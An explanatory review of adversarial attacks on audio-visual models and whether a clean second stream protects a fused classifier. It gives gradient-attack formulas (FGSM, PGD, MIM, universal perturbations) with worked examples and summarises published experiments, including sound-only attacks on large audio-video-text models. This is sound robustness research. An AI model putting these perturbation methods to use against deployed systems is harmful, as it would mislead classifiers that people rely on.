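# Whether combining sound and image makes a model robust to attacks on one of them

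## What is an attack on one stream of an audio-visual model?

An audio-visual model is a machine-learning model that takes both sound and images as input. It might name the event in a video clip, transcribe speech using the speaker's voice and lip movements, confirm a person's identity from voice and face, or answer questions about a video. Each input is called a stream (many papers say "modality"). An attack on one stream alters only the sound or only the images, usually by too little for a person to notice. The model is robust to such an attack if the unaltered stream keeps its answer correct.

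### One clip through the model

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, built a simple classifier that identifies the event in a video, such as someone playing the cello. It takes six seconds of sound and the single video frame at the middle of those six seconds. The sound enters as a waveform, a list of 66,150 numbers (11,025 per second) that record air pressure over time. An audio encoder, a neural network with eight convolutional layers, reduces this list to 512 numbers, called features. An image encoder (ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network) turns the frame into another 512. The fusion step combines the two sets, here by placing one after the other, and a final layer converts the resulting 1,024 numbers into a probability for each class. In one of their datasets, the classes are 11 musical instruments, including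 cello and acoustic guitar.

Training lowers a model's loss, and an attacker wants to raise it. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If the correct class is "cello" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

Designers can join the streams at other points. Early fusion combines them near the inputs, before a single model processes both. Late fusion runs a separate model on each stream and merges the predictions by averaging, voting or learned weights. *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* (2024) lists an intermediate kind between these. Joining learned features, as the cello classifier does, is usually called middle fusion. The larger system that Li, Qu and colleagues attacked in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale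 Audio Visual Learning* (2022) also joins learned features. However, the survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) counts any joining of features straight after extraction as early fusion, so different papers can call the same network early or middle fusion.

Tian and Xu compared five forms of middle fusion. Summation adds the sound and image features number by number, while concatenation keeps them side by side. Two gated versions multiply each image feature by a value between 0 and 1 computed from the sound, and each sound feature by one computed from the image. One version then sums the results and the other concatenates them. The fifth, FiLM, rescales the image features with numbers computed from the sound and then adds the sound features. With gating or FiLM, changing only the sound also changes the image features that reach the classifier.

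### Why two streams should be safer than one

Intuitively, combining sound and image should protect a model, because if a passing lorry drowns out the cello, the bow and strings are still visible. *Multimodal Machine Learning* makes the general claim that observing the same phenomenon through several modalities "may allow for more robust predictions". Researchers in audio-visual speech recognition have relied on this benefit most. Li and colleagues accept that both streams carry the same information, but they call the wider claim a "vague notion" and prove that there is some clip on which an attack on one stream changes the combined model's label. This means that combining the streams does not always protect the model, but only experiments can show how often such clips occur and how large a change to the stream is needed.

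Adding a second stream can make human perception less accurate. In *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, McGurk and MacDonald (1976) showed adults a film of a woman whose lips formed the syllable "ga" while the soundtrack carried "ba". The adults reported hearing "da", a syllable present in neither stream. When the same people heard the soundtrack without the picture, they correctly reported "ba". Psychologists now call this the McGurk effect, and it inspired Tian and Xu's attacks.

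The McGurk effect varies between people and between recordings. According to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*, about 98% of adults and 80% of preschool children in the original work reported the illusory syllable. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) tested 307 people on nine recordings and found the illusion on 48% of trials in China and 44% in the United States. Some people never experienced it and others always did, and the rate for individual recordings ranged from 14% to 83%. They also point to studies in which noise on the soundtrack made the illusion more common, which fits a theory that the brain gives a sense less weight as it becomes less reliable.

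A trained classifier doesn't necessarily weigh its streams that way. The parallel is also limited because both of McGurk and MacDonald's recordings were clean, and the misperception came from pairing them. Someone attacking a model keeps the original pairing and computes a small change to one stream, designed to exploit that model's weaknesses.

### The attacker's problem

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct answer, such as "cello", to make the model give any other answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a wrong answer the attacker picked in advance, such as "guitar".

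For the untargeted case, Tian and Xu give each stream its own limit. Write $x_a$ for the sound, $x_v$ for the frame, $y$ for the correct label, $F$ for the model and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for changes $\delta_a$ and $\delta_v$ that solve

$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v} L\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\;x_v+\delta_v),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_a\|_p\le\epsilon_a,\;\;\|\delta_v\|_p\le\epsilon_v .$$

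The limits $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$ are the perturbation budgets for sound and image. If $\epsilon_v=0$, the frame can't be changed and the attack is sound-only; if $\epsilon_a=0$, it is image-only. If both are above zero, the attack is joint. Even in a sound-only attack, the formula includes the clean frame $x_v$, because the attacker searches for the sound that does the most damage when paired with that frame. The attack therefore uses the clean frame, as the defence does.

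The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the change (0.03, −0.04), the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.04 and the $\ell_2$ norm is 0.05. The difference can be much larger for long inputs. Tian and Xu used $\ell_\infty$ budgets, 0.06 in several experiments, while Li and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. Shifting all 66,150 samples of the cello waveform by 0.06 produces an $\ell_2$ norm of about 15, so the two budgets can't be compared directly. Budgets for sound and images are hard to compare even under the same norm, because air pressure and brightness have no common scale.

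Work on sound often measures the size of a perturbation in decibels. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the original recording. Their first attack on a speech-to-text system needed a perturbation of −31 dB on average, so its peak was roughly 3% of the recording's. They liken this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

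### Computing the perturbation

The usual attacks rely on the gradient, a list that records, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one step of full size. For a sound-only attack,

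$$x_a^{\text{adv}} = x_a + \epsilon_a\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a} L(x_a,x_v,y)\big).$$

Suppose the input is two numbers, (0.50, 0.20), the gradient of the loss is (2.0, −0.1), and the budget is 0.01. The attack moves each number by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient's sign, giving (0.51, 0.19). The loss rises by about 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.021. Both numbers move by the full budget, but the first accounts for nearly all of the increase.

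A rise of 0.021 is harmless, but real inputs have tens of thousands of numbers, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is what makes models vulnerable. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With weights of 0.1 and a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.001, changing each of the waveform's 66,150 samples by no more than 0.001 would shift the output by about 6.6.

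FGSM assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, drops that assumption. It takes small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed region:

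$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back, or projection. In the two-number example with steps of 0.004, three steps upward would carry the first value to 0.512, and the projection returns it to 0.510. If the gradient of the second value changes sign after the first step, PGD reverses course, from 0.196 to 0.200 and then 0.204. FGSM would have stayed at 0.19. For an $\ell_2$ budget, Li and colleagues divide the gradient by its norm in place of taking signs.

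Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on image experiments, but it explains why withstanding only FGSM is weak evidence that a model is robust.

All of these formulas need the model's gradients, and so its parameters. Researchers call that white-box access. A black-box attacker lacks it, and can instead compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. PGD is not ideal for this, since many small steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the model that supplied the gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed the problem with a running average of directions. Their momentum iterative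 method (MIM) updates

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier directions survives; at $\mu=0$ the method reduces to repeated FGSM. On the image classifier that supplied the gradients, repeated FGSM and MIM both succeeded every time, against 72.3% for one-step FGSM. On a second classifier that the attacker had not used, MIM succeeded on 48.8% of images, one-step FGSM on 28.2% and repeated FGSM on 22.8%.

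The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each clip. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on most inputs, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest perturbation that changed its label, then projected the pattern back within a size limit. With a limit of 10 on images whose largest values were around 250, single patterns changed the labels of about 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network.

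In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to sound-only attacks on large models that take sound, video and a written question. They trained one shared sound perturbation over many clips, with white-box access and an $\ell_\infty$ budget. This is harder for the attacker than the per-clip problem above, because a shared perturbation cannot adapt to the picture in each clip. Li and colleagues also call their perturbations "universal", but their formula takes the maximum separately for each clip.

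### Changing the sound or changing its features

Tian and Xu's encoder reads the waveform directly. Many other systems first convert the waveform into a more compact description, such as a table of the energy in each band of pitch at each moment. The speech system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, for example, condenses 16,000 samples a second into 50 frames a second. An attacker on such a system can alter either the recording or the table. Altering the table assumes more, because the attacker needs either access to the software after the conversion step or a recording that would produce the altered table.

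*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) describes an earlier general-purpose attack that produced altered spectrograms (pictures of energy by pitch and time) but no altered audio, because its designers could not pass gradients back through the conversion from audio to spectrogram. Carlini and Wagner passed gradients through that conversion and changed the waveform directly, though they still fed the file straight into the model without playing it through a loudspeaker. Li and colleagues' audio encoder takes a spectrogram as input, and they add their perturbation to the spectrogram. Their results therefore concern an attacker who can change data inside the pipeline, whereas Tian and Xu's attacker only needs to edit the audio file.

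### Neither noise nor silence

Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because its effects on the output mostly cancel out. In the linear example above, random changes of plus or minus 0.001 to each of the 66,150 samples would typically shift the output by about 0.026, roughly 250 times less than the adversarial pattern. Training on noise also does little to prepare a model for the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary version and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples. A combined model that works well on a noisy street may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack.

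A missing stream is also different from an attacked one. *Multimodal Machine Learning* lists being able to work without one stream among the benefits of fusion, and notes that late fusion makes this easier. But the system can usually detect that a stream is missing and ignore it. An attacked recording of a cello still sounds like a cello to a listener, while the features the model extracts from it may be strong evidence for a guitar. Silencing the recording would also usually exceed the limit on how much the attacker may change it, because it changes every sample by that sample's full value.

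When an attacker alters the sound, experimenters can compare the combined model with two simpler ones. The attacked baseline is a model that uses only the altered sound. If the combined model beats it, the clean frame has helped. The clean baseline is a model that uses only the frame, so an attack on the sound can't affect it. If the combined model does worse than the clean baseline, ignoring the sound would have been better, and this can happen even when the combined model comfortably beats the attacked baseline.

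## Does adding the second stream help an event classifier under attack?

For event classifiers, the answer depends on the baseline. Tian and Xu were among the first to study the question, and their published figures allow both comparisons. When one stream is attacked, their combined model does better than a model that has only the attacked stream, but worse than a model that has only the clean one. Papers often run these two findings together, so the same experiment can fairly be described as showing that the second stream helps or that it hurts.

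### The test

Tian and Xu worked mainly with two datasets. MIT-MUSIC has 520 clean video recordings of instrumental solos, with 104 kept for testing. Kinetics-Sounds has 15,516 ten-second YouTube clips of 27 human actions, such as chopping wood, ripping paper and tap dancing, with 3,103 kept for testing. These clips are messier, and in some the sound has little to do with the picture. The supplement adds a third dataset, AVE, which has 4,143 videos of 28 kinds of event, with 402 kept for testing.

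On each dataset they trained the combined classifier described above, a sound-only model and an image-only model. The networks are small and old by current standards. The combined model was the most accurate of the three on clean clips from every dataset. It identified 88.46% of the MIT-MUSIC test videos, against 81.73% for images alone and 59.62% for sound alone. On Kinetics-Sounds the figures were 72.42%, 66.08% and 35.99%. Without an attack, then, adding sound to images helps, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points on each dataset.

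They then attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and MIM, using ten steps for the latter two.

### One-step attacks

On MIT-MUSIC, the combined model classifies 92 of the 104 videos correctly when both inputs are clean. An FGSM attack on the sound, with a budget of 0.06, cuts that to 54 (51.92%). The same attack leaves the sound-only model with none right, so the clean frame clearly helps. But the image-only model still gets 85 right (81.73%), so including the attacked sound makes the combined model worse by a net 31 videos.

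Attacking the images produces the same ordering. The clean sound-only model gets 62 videos right (59.62%), the combined model 47 (45.19%) and the attacked image-only model 12 (11.54%). Adding clean sound to the attacked images therefore raises the number of correct videos by 35, but the total is still 15 lower than with sound alone.

A gap of 15 videos out of 104 could be partly due to chance. Kinetics-Sounds provides firmer evidence because it has about thirty times as many test clips (3,103). When sound is attacked, the combined model scores 36.40%, between the attacked sound-only model at 1.87% and the clean image-only model at 66.08%. When images are attacked, it scores 26.35%, between the attacked image-only model at 18.72% and the clean sound-only model at 35.99%. The smallest of these differences, under 8 points, is several times what sampling error would produce with this many clips.

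The table gives the scores on all three datasets at a budget of 0.06. The last column shows where the combined model falls between its two baselines, from 0% if it did no better than the attacked baseline to 100% if it matched the clean one. For the attack on MIT-MUSIC images, this is (45.19 − 11.54) / (59.62 − 11.54), or 70%.

| Dataset | Attack | Stream attacked | Attacked baseline (%) | Combined model (%) | Clean baseline (%) | Share of gap closed |
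|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | FGSM | Sound | 0.00 | 51.92 | 81.73 | 64% |
| MIT-MUSIC | FGSM | Images | 11.54 | 45.19 | 59.62 | 70% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | Sound | 1.87 | 36.40 | 66.08 | 54% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | Images | 18.72 | 26.35 | 35.99 | 44% |
| AVE | FGSM | Sound | 1.24 | 40.55 | 65.17 | 61% |
| AVE | FGSM | Images | 17.66 | 24.88 | 29.85 | 59% |
| MIT-MUSIC | MIM | Sound | 0.00 | 20.19 | 81.73 | 25% |
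| MIT-MUSIC | MIM | Images | 11.54 | 16.35 | 59.62 | 10% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | MIM | Sound | 0.10 | 11.18 | 66.08 | 17% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | MIM | Images | 5.77 | 9.63 | 35.99 | 13% |
| AVE | MIM | Sound | 0.00 | 15.17 | 65.17 | 23% |
| AVE | MIM | Images | 5.22 | 10.20 | 29.85 | 20% |

The combined model's accuracy lies between those of the two baselines in every row. With no perturbation, or a weak enough one, it beats both, so there must be some budget at which it drops below the baseline that uses only the unattacked stream. Tian and Xu's plots of accuracy against budget show this crossing. It comes after a smaller loss when the attack is on the sound, because sound adds so little to the model's accuracy. On MIT-MUSIC, the combined model falls below the image-only model once an attack on the sound makes it classify eight fewer videos correctly, whereas an attack on the images has to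 reduce that number by more than 30 before the sound-only model overtakes it.

The combined model fell below the clean baseline with all five fusion methods that Tian and Xu tried, so the result also does not depend on joining the features by concatenation.

### Stronger attacks and a larger budget

FGSM is a weak test, so the lower half of the table better shows what a capable attacker could do. Under MIM at the same budget, the combined model correctly classifies 21 of the 104 MIT-MUSIC videos when the attack is on the sound and 17 when it is on the images. Across the three datasets, the combined model closes 44–70% of the gap under FGSM but only 10–25% under MIM.

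The benefit of a clean soundtrack nearly disappears. With images attacked on MIT-MUSIC, the combined model classifies 17 videos correctly, against 12 for the image-only model, which is too close to tell from luck. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy is 9.63% against 5.77%, a real difference but of little practical use. Oddly, the image-only model on MIT-MUSIC scores exactly 11.54% under both FGSM and MIM, although switching to MIM cut the same kind of model's accuracy by more than two thirds on Kinetics-Sounds. If the MIM attack on the MIT-MUSIC model was weaker than it should have been, the comparison understates how much the clean sound helped.

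Tian and Xu's main results table reports FGSM accuracy for the same model and dataset as 50.00% with sound attacked and 25.00% with images attacked, rather than 51.92% and 45.19%. The figures differ because, according to the caption in the published version, the table uses a budget of 0.12 for an attack on one stream and 0.06 per stream for an attack on both, presumably to keep the total budget equal. Doubling the budget barely changes accuracy under the one-step attack on sound, but the combined model misclassifies another 21 videos when the attack is on images.

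The study's most striking results also come from the larger budget, 0.12. Under MIM, the combined model's accuracy on MIT-MUSIC falls from 88.46% to 6.73% when only the sound is attacked and to 1.92% when only the images are. On Kinetics-Sounds it falls from 72.42% to 3.87% and 1.55%. PGD does almost as much damage, lowering accuracy to 13.46% and 1.92% on MIT-MUSIC and to 6.22% and 1.90% on Kinetics-Sounds. Random guessing among MIT-MUSIC's 11 instruments would be right about 9% of the time. The MIM scores on that dataset are lower, so the perturbation is steering the model away from the correct answer even though one of its two inputs is untouched.

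That 1.92% can't be compared with the attacked image-only model's 11.54%, because the two figures come from different attack budgets, so they don't show that the clean sound made things worse. Tian and Xu report attacked baselines for FGSM and MIM only at 0.06, and none for PGD, which leaves only the clean baselines for comparison at 0.12. The combined model scores 75 points below them with sound attacked and 58 points below with images attacked. Tian and Xu describe these results as drops of 91.76% and 96.77%, which are relative to the clean baselines and would be slightly different if measured from the combined model's own clean score.

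If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.06 is about 15 of the usual 255 brightness levels, and 0.12 is about 31. Tian and Xu describe the attacked frames they show as almost indistinguishable from the originals. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, a change of 0.06 to every sample would be easier to hear in a quiet passage than in a loud one.

### Is the clean baseline a fair comparison?

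One can object that the clean baseline assumes too much, because switching to the image-only model requires knowing that the sound is under attack. For this reason, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls a model that leaves out the attacked stream an "oracle" and treats its score as an upper bound. On this view, a model that uses both streams falls short of the clean baseline partly because the attacked input has not been identified.

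The objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on the attacker. Suppose a designer must choose one of the three models in advance, and the attacker then targets whichever stream lowers accuracy more. On MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, accuracy falls to 11.54% for the image-only model and to zero for the sound-only model, while the combined model keeps at least 45.19%. Tian and Xu do not make this calculation, but the ranking is the same in their figures for all three datasets and both attacks. Under MIM, however, the combined model's advantage over the image-only model is only four or five points.

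If the attacker is as likely to attack the sound as the images, the image-only model averages 42.4% over the two cases on Kinetics-Sounds under FGSM, and the combined model averages 31.4%. The image-only model also has the higher average in four of the other five combinations of dataset and attack, sometimes by a wide margin. The exception is FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, where the combined model leads by two points. If the attacker can alter only the sound, for instance by editing a soundtrack, leaving the sound out is clearly better at this budget.

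A second stream also gives a more powerful attacker a second input to alter. When FGSM perturbs both streams on Kinetics-Sounds, the combined model scores 8.09%, while the image-only model scores 18.72% under the corresponding image attack. On MIT-MUSIC, the combined model does better, scoring 15.38% to the image-only model's 11.54%. Tian and Xu conclude that using both streams is only sometimes safer under a joint attack.

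The clean baseline is still useful because it measures how much correct information was available during the attack. In the sound attacks on MIT-MUSIC, the frames alone gave 85 correct answers. A classifier that could recognise which stream to ignore would have matched that number, but the combined model fell short. However, a model can also reach the clean baseline under sound attacks by ignoring sound altogether. Such a model would fail when the images are attacked, so a claim of robustness needs both comparisons for each stream.

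### Finding the source of a sound

Tian and Xu also tested whether an attack changes where in the picture a model places the source of a sound. They trained a version of the classifier that divides the frame into regions and gives each one a weight. If $f_a$ is the list of sound features and $f_v^i$ the list of image features for region $i$, the weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(f_a\cdot f_v^i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_a\cdot f_v^j)} .$$

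The model gives a high weight to image regions whose features match the sound. Suppose there are only two regions, a cello with a match score of 3 and a curtain with a match score of 1. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If an attack on the sound swaps the two scores, the curtain gets 0.88, although no pixel has changed. The classifier uses the weighted average of the regions as its image features, so those features now come mostly from the curtain.

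The model had learned to locate sounding objects from event labels alone. On clean clips of a person playing the cello or shuffling cards, its high weights fell on the object making the sound. After an attack on the sound, the frame or both, they fell elsewhere. The attacks only raised the classification loss and used no measure of localisation error.

The evidence is a set of illustrated examples without accuracy scores, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. It may also apply less to newer systems. *Do Audio-Visual Segmentation Models Truly Segment Sounding Objects?* (2025) found that leading models for outlining sounding objects mostly pick out whatever is visually prominent, regardless of the audio. Perturbing the soundtrack would affect such models less, but only because they make little use of the audio to begin with.

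### Two clean streams against one

Yang, Lin and colleagues tested whether two clean streams can protect a model when one cannot. They used EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 first-person video clips in which the model must name the action as a verb and a noun. Their classifier takes three inputs: video frames, the estimated motion between frames, and sound as a spectrogram. On clean clips, it chose the correct verb from 126 options 59.0% of the time.

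When one of the model's three streams was attacked, the two clean ones made almost no difference to the outcome. A ten-step PGD attack on the sound alone reduced the model's score to 0.1%, while a model trained without sound scored 53.9%. Attacking only the frames also left 0.1%, against 55.8% for a model without frames, and attacking only the motion left 0.2%, against 50.0% for a model without motion.

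Their conclusion about the attacked baseline differs from what Tian and Xu's figures suggest. On the harder tasks, including this one, they found the combined models "not significantly better than a unimodal model under the same attack". Attack strength probably explains the disagreement. When the attacked combined model scores 0.1%, a single-stream model can't do noticeably worse, and the combined model's advantage in Tian and Xu's results was already shrinking as they moved from FGSM to MIM. The results for the clean baseline agree completely.

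These two early studies both warn that a second stream may not bring robustness, but Tian and Xu base their warning mainly on the clean baseline, while Yang, Lin and colleagues base the one just quoted on the attacked baseline.

### When keeping the attacked stream helps

In at least one published case, a combined model does better with a stream attacked than with that stream removed. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, trained a combined classifier on Kinetics-Sounds with ResNet18 encoders for both streams. It scored 64.3% on clean clips. They then attacked one stream at a time with PGD and, in a separate test, removed one stream from the same trained model.

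Accuracy fell to 11.0% when the sound was attacked, compared with 23.0% when it was missing, which fits the earlier pattern. But when the images were attacked, accuracy was 61.6%, well above the 48.0% without them.

Two features of the experiment limit how strongly this result counts against Tian and Xu. First, the attack on the images was very small. Its budget was an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.0, which, if spread evenly, would change each of the 150,528 numbers in a standard 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.0026. The crossing in Tian and Xu's plots already implied that a combined model should stay above the clean baseline when the perturbation is small enough. Second, the 48.0% came from removing a stream from a model trained with both, which reduces accuracy more than training a new model on the remaining stream would. It is therefore probably lower than a proper clean baseline.

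### Newer networks

All of these classifiers use convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbouring patches of the input. Many newer classifiers are transformers, in which each part of the input can use information directly from every other part. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats both comparisons on a transformer-based event classifier for attacks on each stream.

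*Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It reports attacks on only the video input of CAV-MAE, a transformer pretrained on sound and video together and then fine-tuned to classify events. On Kinetics50, a set of 50 kinds of human action, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 43.2% under FGSM and 31.4% under PGD. Given only the clean sound, the model scored 46.0%. On VGGSound, which has 309 kinds of event, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 39.1% under FGSM and 36.3% under PGD, compared with 51.9% from the clean sound alone. In all four cases, the model did worse with the attacked video than with the sound alone, although the margin for FGSM on Kinetics50 is under three points.

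This extends Tian and Xu's clean-baseline result to a transformer, but only for attacks on images. Zhao and colleagues did not attack the sound because gradients could not pass through their audio processing. They also did not attack a video-only model, so we cannot tell how much the clean sound helped. Their version of PGD, as printed, follows the raw gradient instead of its sign, and a more standard attack might have lowered the scores further.

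Other work does not fill this gap. Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked a transformer trained from scratch on VGGSound. Its accuracy was 43.1% under PGD on the images and 22.8% under PGD on the sound, but they reported no single-stream scores for it. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained eight event classifiers on Kinetics-Sounds, all with older convolutional encoders, and designed attacks that perturb both streams. Li and colleagues used the larger AudioSet collection, but their video encoder is also convolutional.

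### Ordinary noise

Zhao and colleagues also tested CAV-MAE on video with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, including blur, snow, fog and compression, and the results contrast with those under attack. Average accuracy on Kinetics50 was 59.9%, above the 46.0% the model gets from clean sound alone. Even fog, which did the most harm, left accuracy at 46.7%. On VGGSound the average was 56.0%, compared with 51.9% from sound alone.

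They added six kinds of noise to the sound: traffic, crowds, rain, wind, thunder and random noise. On Kinetics50 the model averaged 69.3%, slightly more than the 67.0% it gets from clean video alone. On VGGSound it averaged 25.6%, slightly less than the 26.4% it gets from clean video alone.

The intuition about the lorry and the cello holds up reasonably well for interference such as weather or traffic. A stream degraded in this way usually still carries some useful information, and this model gained from it or at worst lost very little. But when an FGSM or PGD attack perturbed the video, even with a budget of only 0.01, including the video hurt the model's performance.

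## Is sound or image the easier stream to attack?

Neither stream is easier to attack in general. Perturbing the sound alone is often enough to break a combined model. Hussain and colleagues did this with success rates of up to 96% against large models that take sound, video and text. Perturbing the images alone is often enough too, and it damaged Tian and Xu's main classifier more than the sound attack did on all three of their datasets. At least one published model loses almost nothing when its sound is attacked. Which stream is easier to attack depends partly on what the labels describe and how well each half of the model processes its input. It also depends on the perturbation budget the experimenters set for each stream, which makes many published rankings hard to interpret.

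### One attack on two datasets

Li, Qu and colleagues ran the same attack on two datasets and got very different rankings of the two streams. The attack used 20 steps of PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. The model's video branch applies filters across both space and time. AudioSet holds about two million ten-second YouTube clips labeled with 527 types of sound event, and they tested on 20,126 of them. Their version of Kinetics-Sounds has 34 event types and 1,504 evaluation clips.

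| Stream attacked | AudioSet, mAP | Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy | Kinetics-Sounds, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 86.5% | 0.853 |
| Sound | 0.310 | 85.6% | 0.851 |
| Video | 0.339 | 6.6% | 0.541 |
| Both | 0.182 | 5.0% | 0.513 |

On AudioSet, attacking the sound does slightly more harm than attacking the video, lowering the combined model's mAP by 0.117 compared with 0.088. The clean video helps a good deal when the sound is attacked. The combined model still scores 0.310, while a sound-only model falls from 0.383 to 0.183. Li, Qu and colleagues give no score for a video-only model, so there is no clean baseline to compare with the combined model's score under the sound attack.

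When only the video is attacked, the combined model scores 0.339, below the 0.383 that the sound-only model scores on clean audio. Attacked video therefore lowers the sound-only score by 0.044, the same amount by which clean video raises it. When both streams are attacked, the combined model scores 0.182, practically the same as the attacked sound-only model, so adding video no longer helps. These comparisons may not be exact, because the results table labels the sound-only model PANNs, the name of a separately published network.

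On Kinetics-Sounds, video is much easier to attack than sound. The attack on sound lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, or about 14 of the 1,504 clips, while the attack on video leaves only about 100 clips correctly classified. Adding a sound attack to the video attack lowers accuracy by less than two more points. The mAP falls much less than accuracy does, to 0.541, because it gives partial credit for a correct label ranked near the top, while accuracy counts only the first answer.

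Li, Qu and colleagues attribute the contrast to which stream is dominant. The AudioSet labels name sounds, so a model trained on them should depend mostly on the soundtrack. Kinetics-Sounds comes from a collection of human actions, which are usually easier to recognise by sight. They left out a sound-only model for this dataset because it performed poorly. If the model makes little use of the sound, perturbing it should have little effect. The small budget can't be the whole reason for the weak effect on Kinetics-Sounds, since the same budget removed more than a quarter of the model's mAP on AudioSet.

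Dominance explains the results on Kinetics-Sounds well but those on AudioSet only partly. Li, Qu and colleagues describe the two streams as about equally robust on AudioSet, whereas attacking sound should have done far more damage than attacking video if the labels determined which stream was easier to attack. Attacking a stream can evidently do a lot of damage even when that stream adds little to the model's score on clean clips.

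### Which stream the model depends on

Hiding part of a stream tests a model's dependence on it more directly than attacking it does, because the result isn't affected by how good the attack is. Zhang, Liang and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on Kinetics-Sounds, which adds the features from an image network and a sound network. They hid randomly chosen stretches of the video, the sound or both, up to 30% of the clip's length. Hiding video reduced accuracy more than hiding the same share of the sound, by a margin of 12.3%. Video also dominated in the results of Li, Qu and colleagues.

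Hiding both streams at the same moments lowered accuracy more than hiding them at different moments, which suggests that each stream can make up for short gaps in the other. With less than 20% hidden, the model still classified at least half the clips correctly.

The classifier that Yang, Wei and colleagues trained on Kinetics-Sounds came to depend on sound and was more vulnerable there. As described earlier, attacking or removing the sound did far more harm than attacking or removing the images. This is the opposite of the pattern in the results above, which suggest that video is the dominant stream on this dataset.

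The difference probably comes from the networks. Yang, Wei and colleagues gave their classifier three still frames from each ten-second clip, whereas Li, Qu and colleagues used a video encoder that can follow movement, and their model was far more accurate on clean clips (86.5%). A soundtrack may help a model recognize tap dancing more than still frames do but less than video does. No study has isolated this factor, although Yang, Wei and colleagues show that the choice of encoder matters. When they replaced the convolutional sound encoder with a transformer, accuracy was 27.0% without sound and 33.9% without images, so the gap between the streams shrank from 25 points in the original classifier to about 7.

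The fusion step can also change which stream is easier to attack, even with the same encoders and data. When Tian and Xu's classifier concatenated the features, FGSM attacks on MIT-MUSIC did more damage through the images than through the sound. Summing the features reversed this. Knowing what the labels describe helps to guess which stream will dominate, but the answer depends on the trained model, so each system has to be tested.

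### Measuring each stream's vulnerability

A model can depend heavily on a stream that is hard to perturb, or lightly on one that is very easy to perturb. Yang, Wei and colleagues combine the two considerations in a formula for classifiers that join features and then apply a linear layer. Consider the correct class and its closest rival. For a given clip, any sound perturbation $\delta_a$ that makes the two classes tie must satisfy

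$$\|\delta_a\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta}{c_a\tau_a}.$$

Here $\zeta_a$ and $\zeta_v$ are the margins, which measure how strongly the sound and the images each favour the correct class over the rival. The factors $c_a$ and $c_v$ set how much each margin counts in the final decision, and $\beta$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the clip. The quantity $\tau_a$ is the fastest rate at which the sound margin can change as the sound changes.

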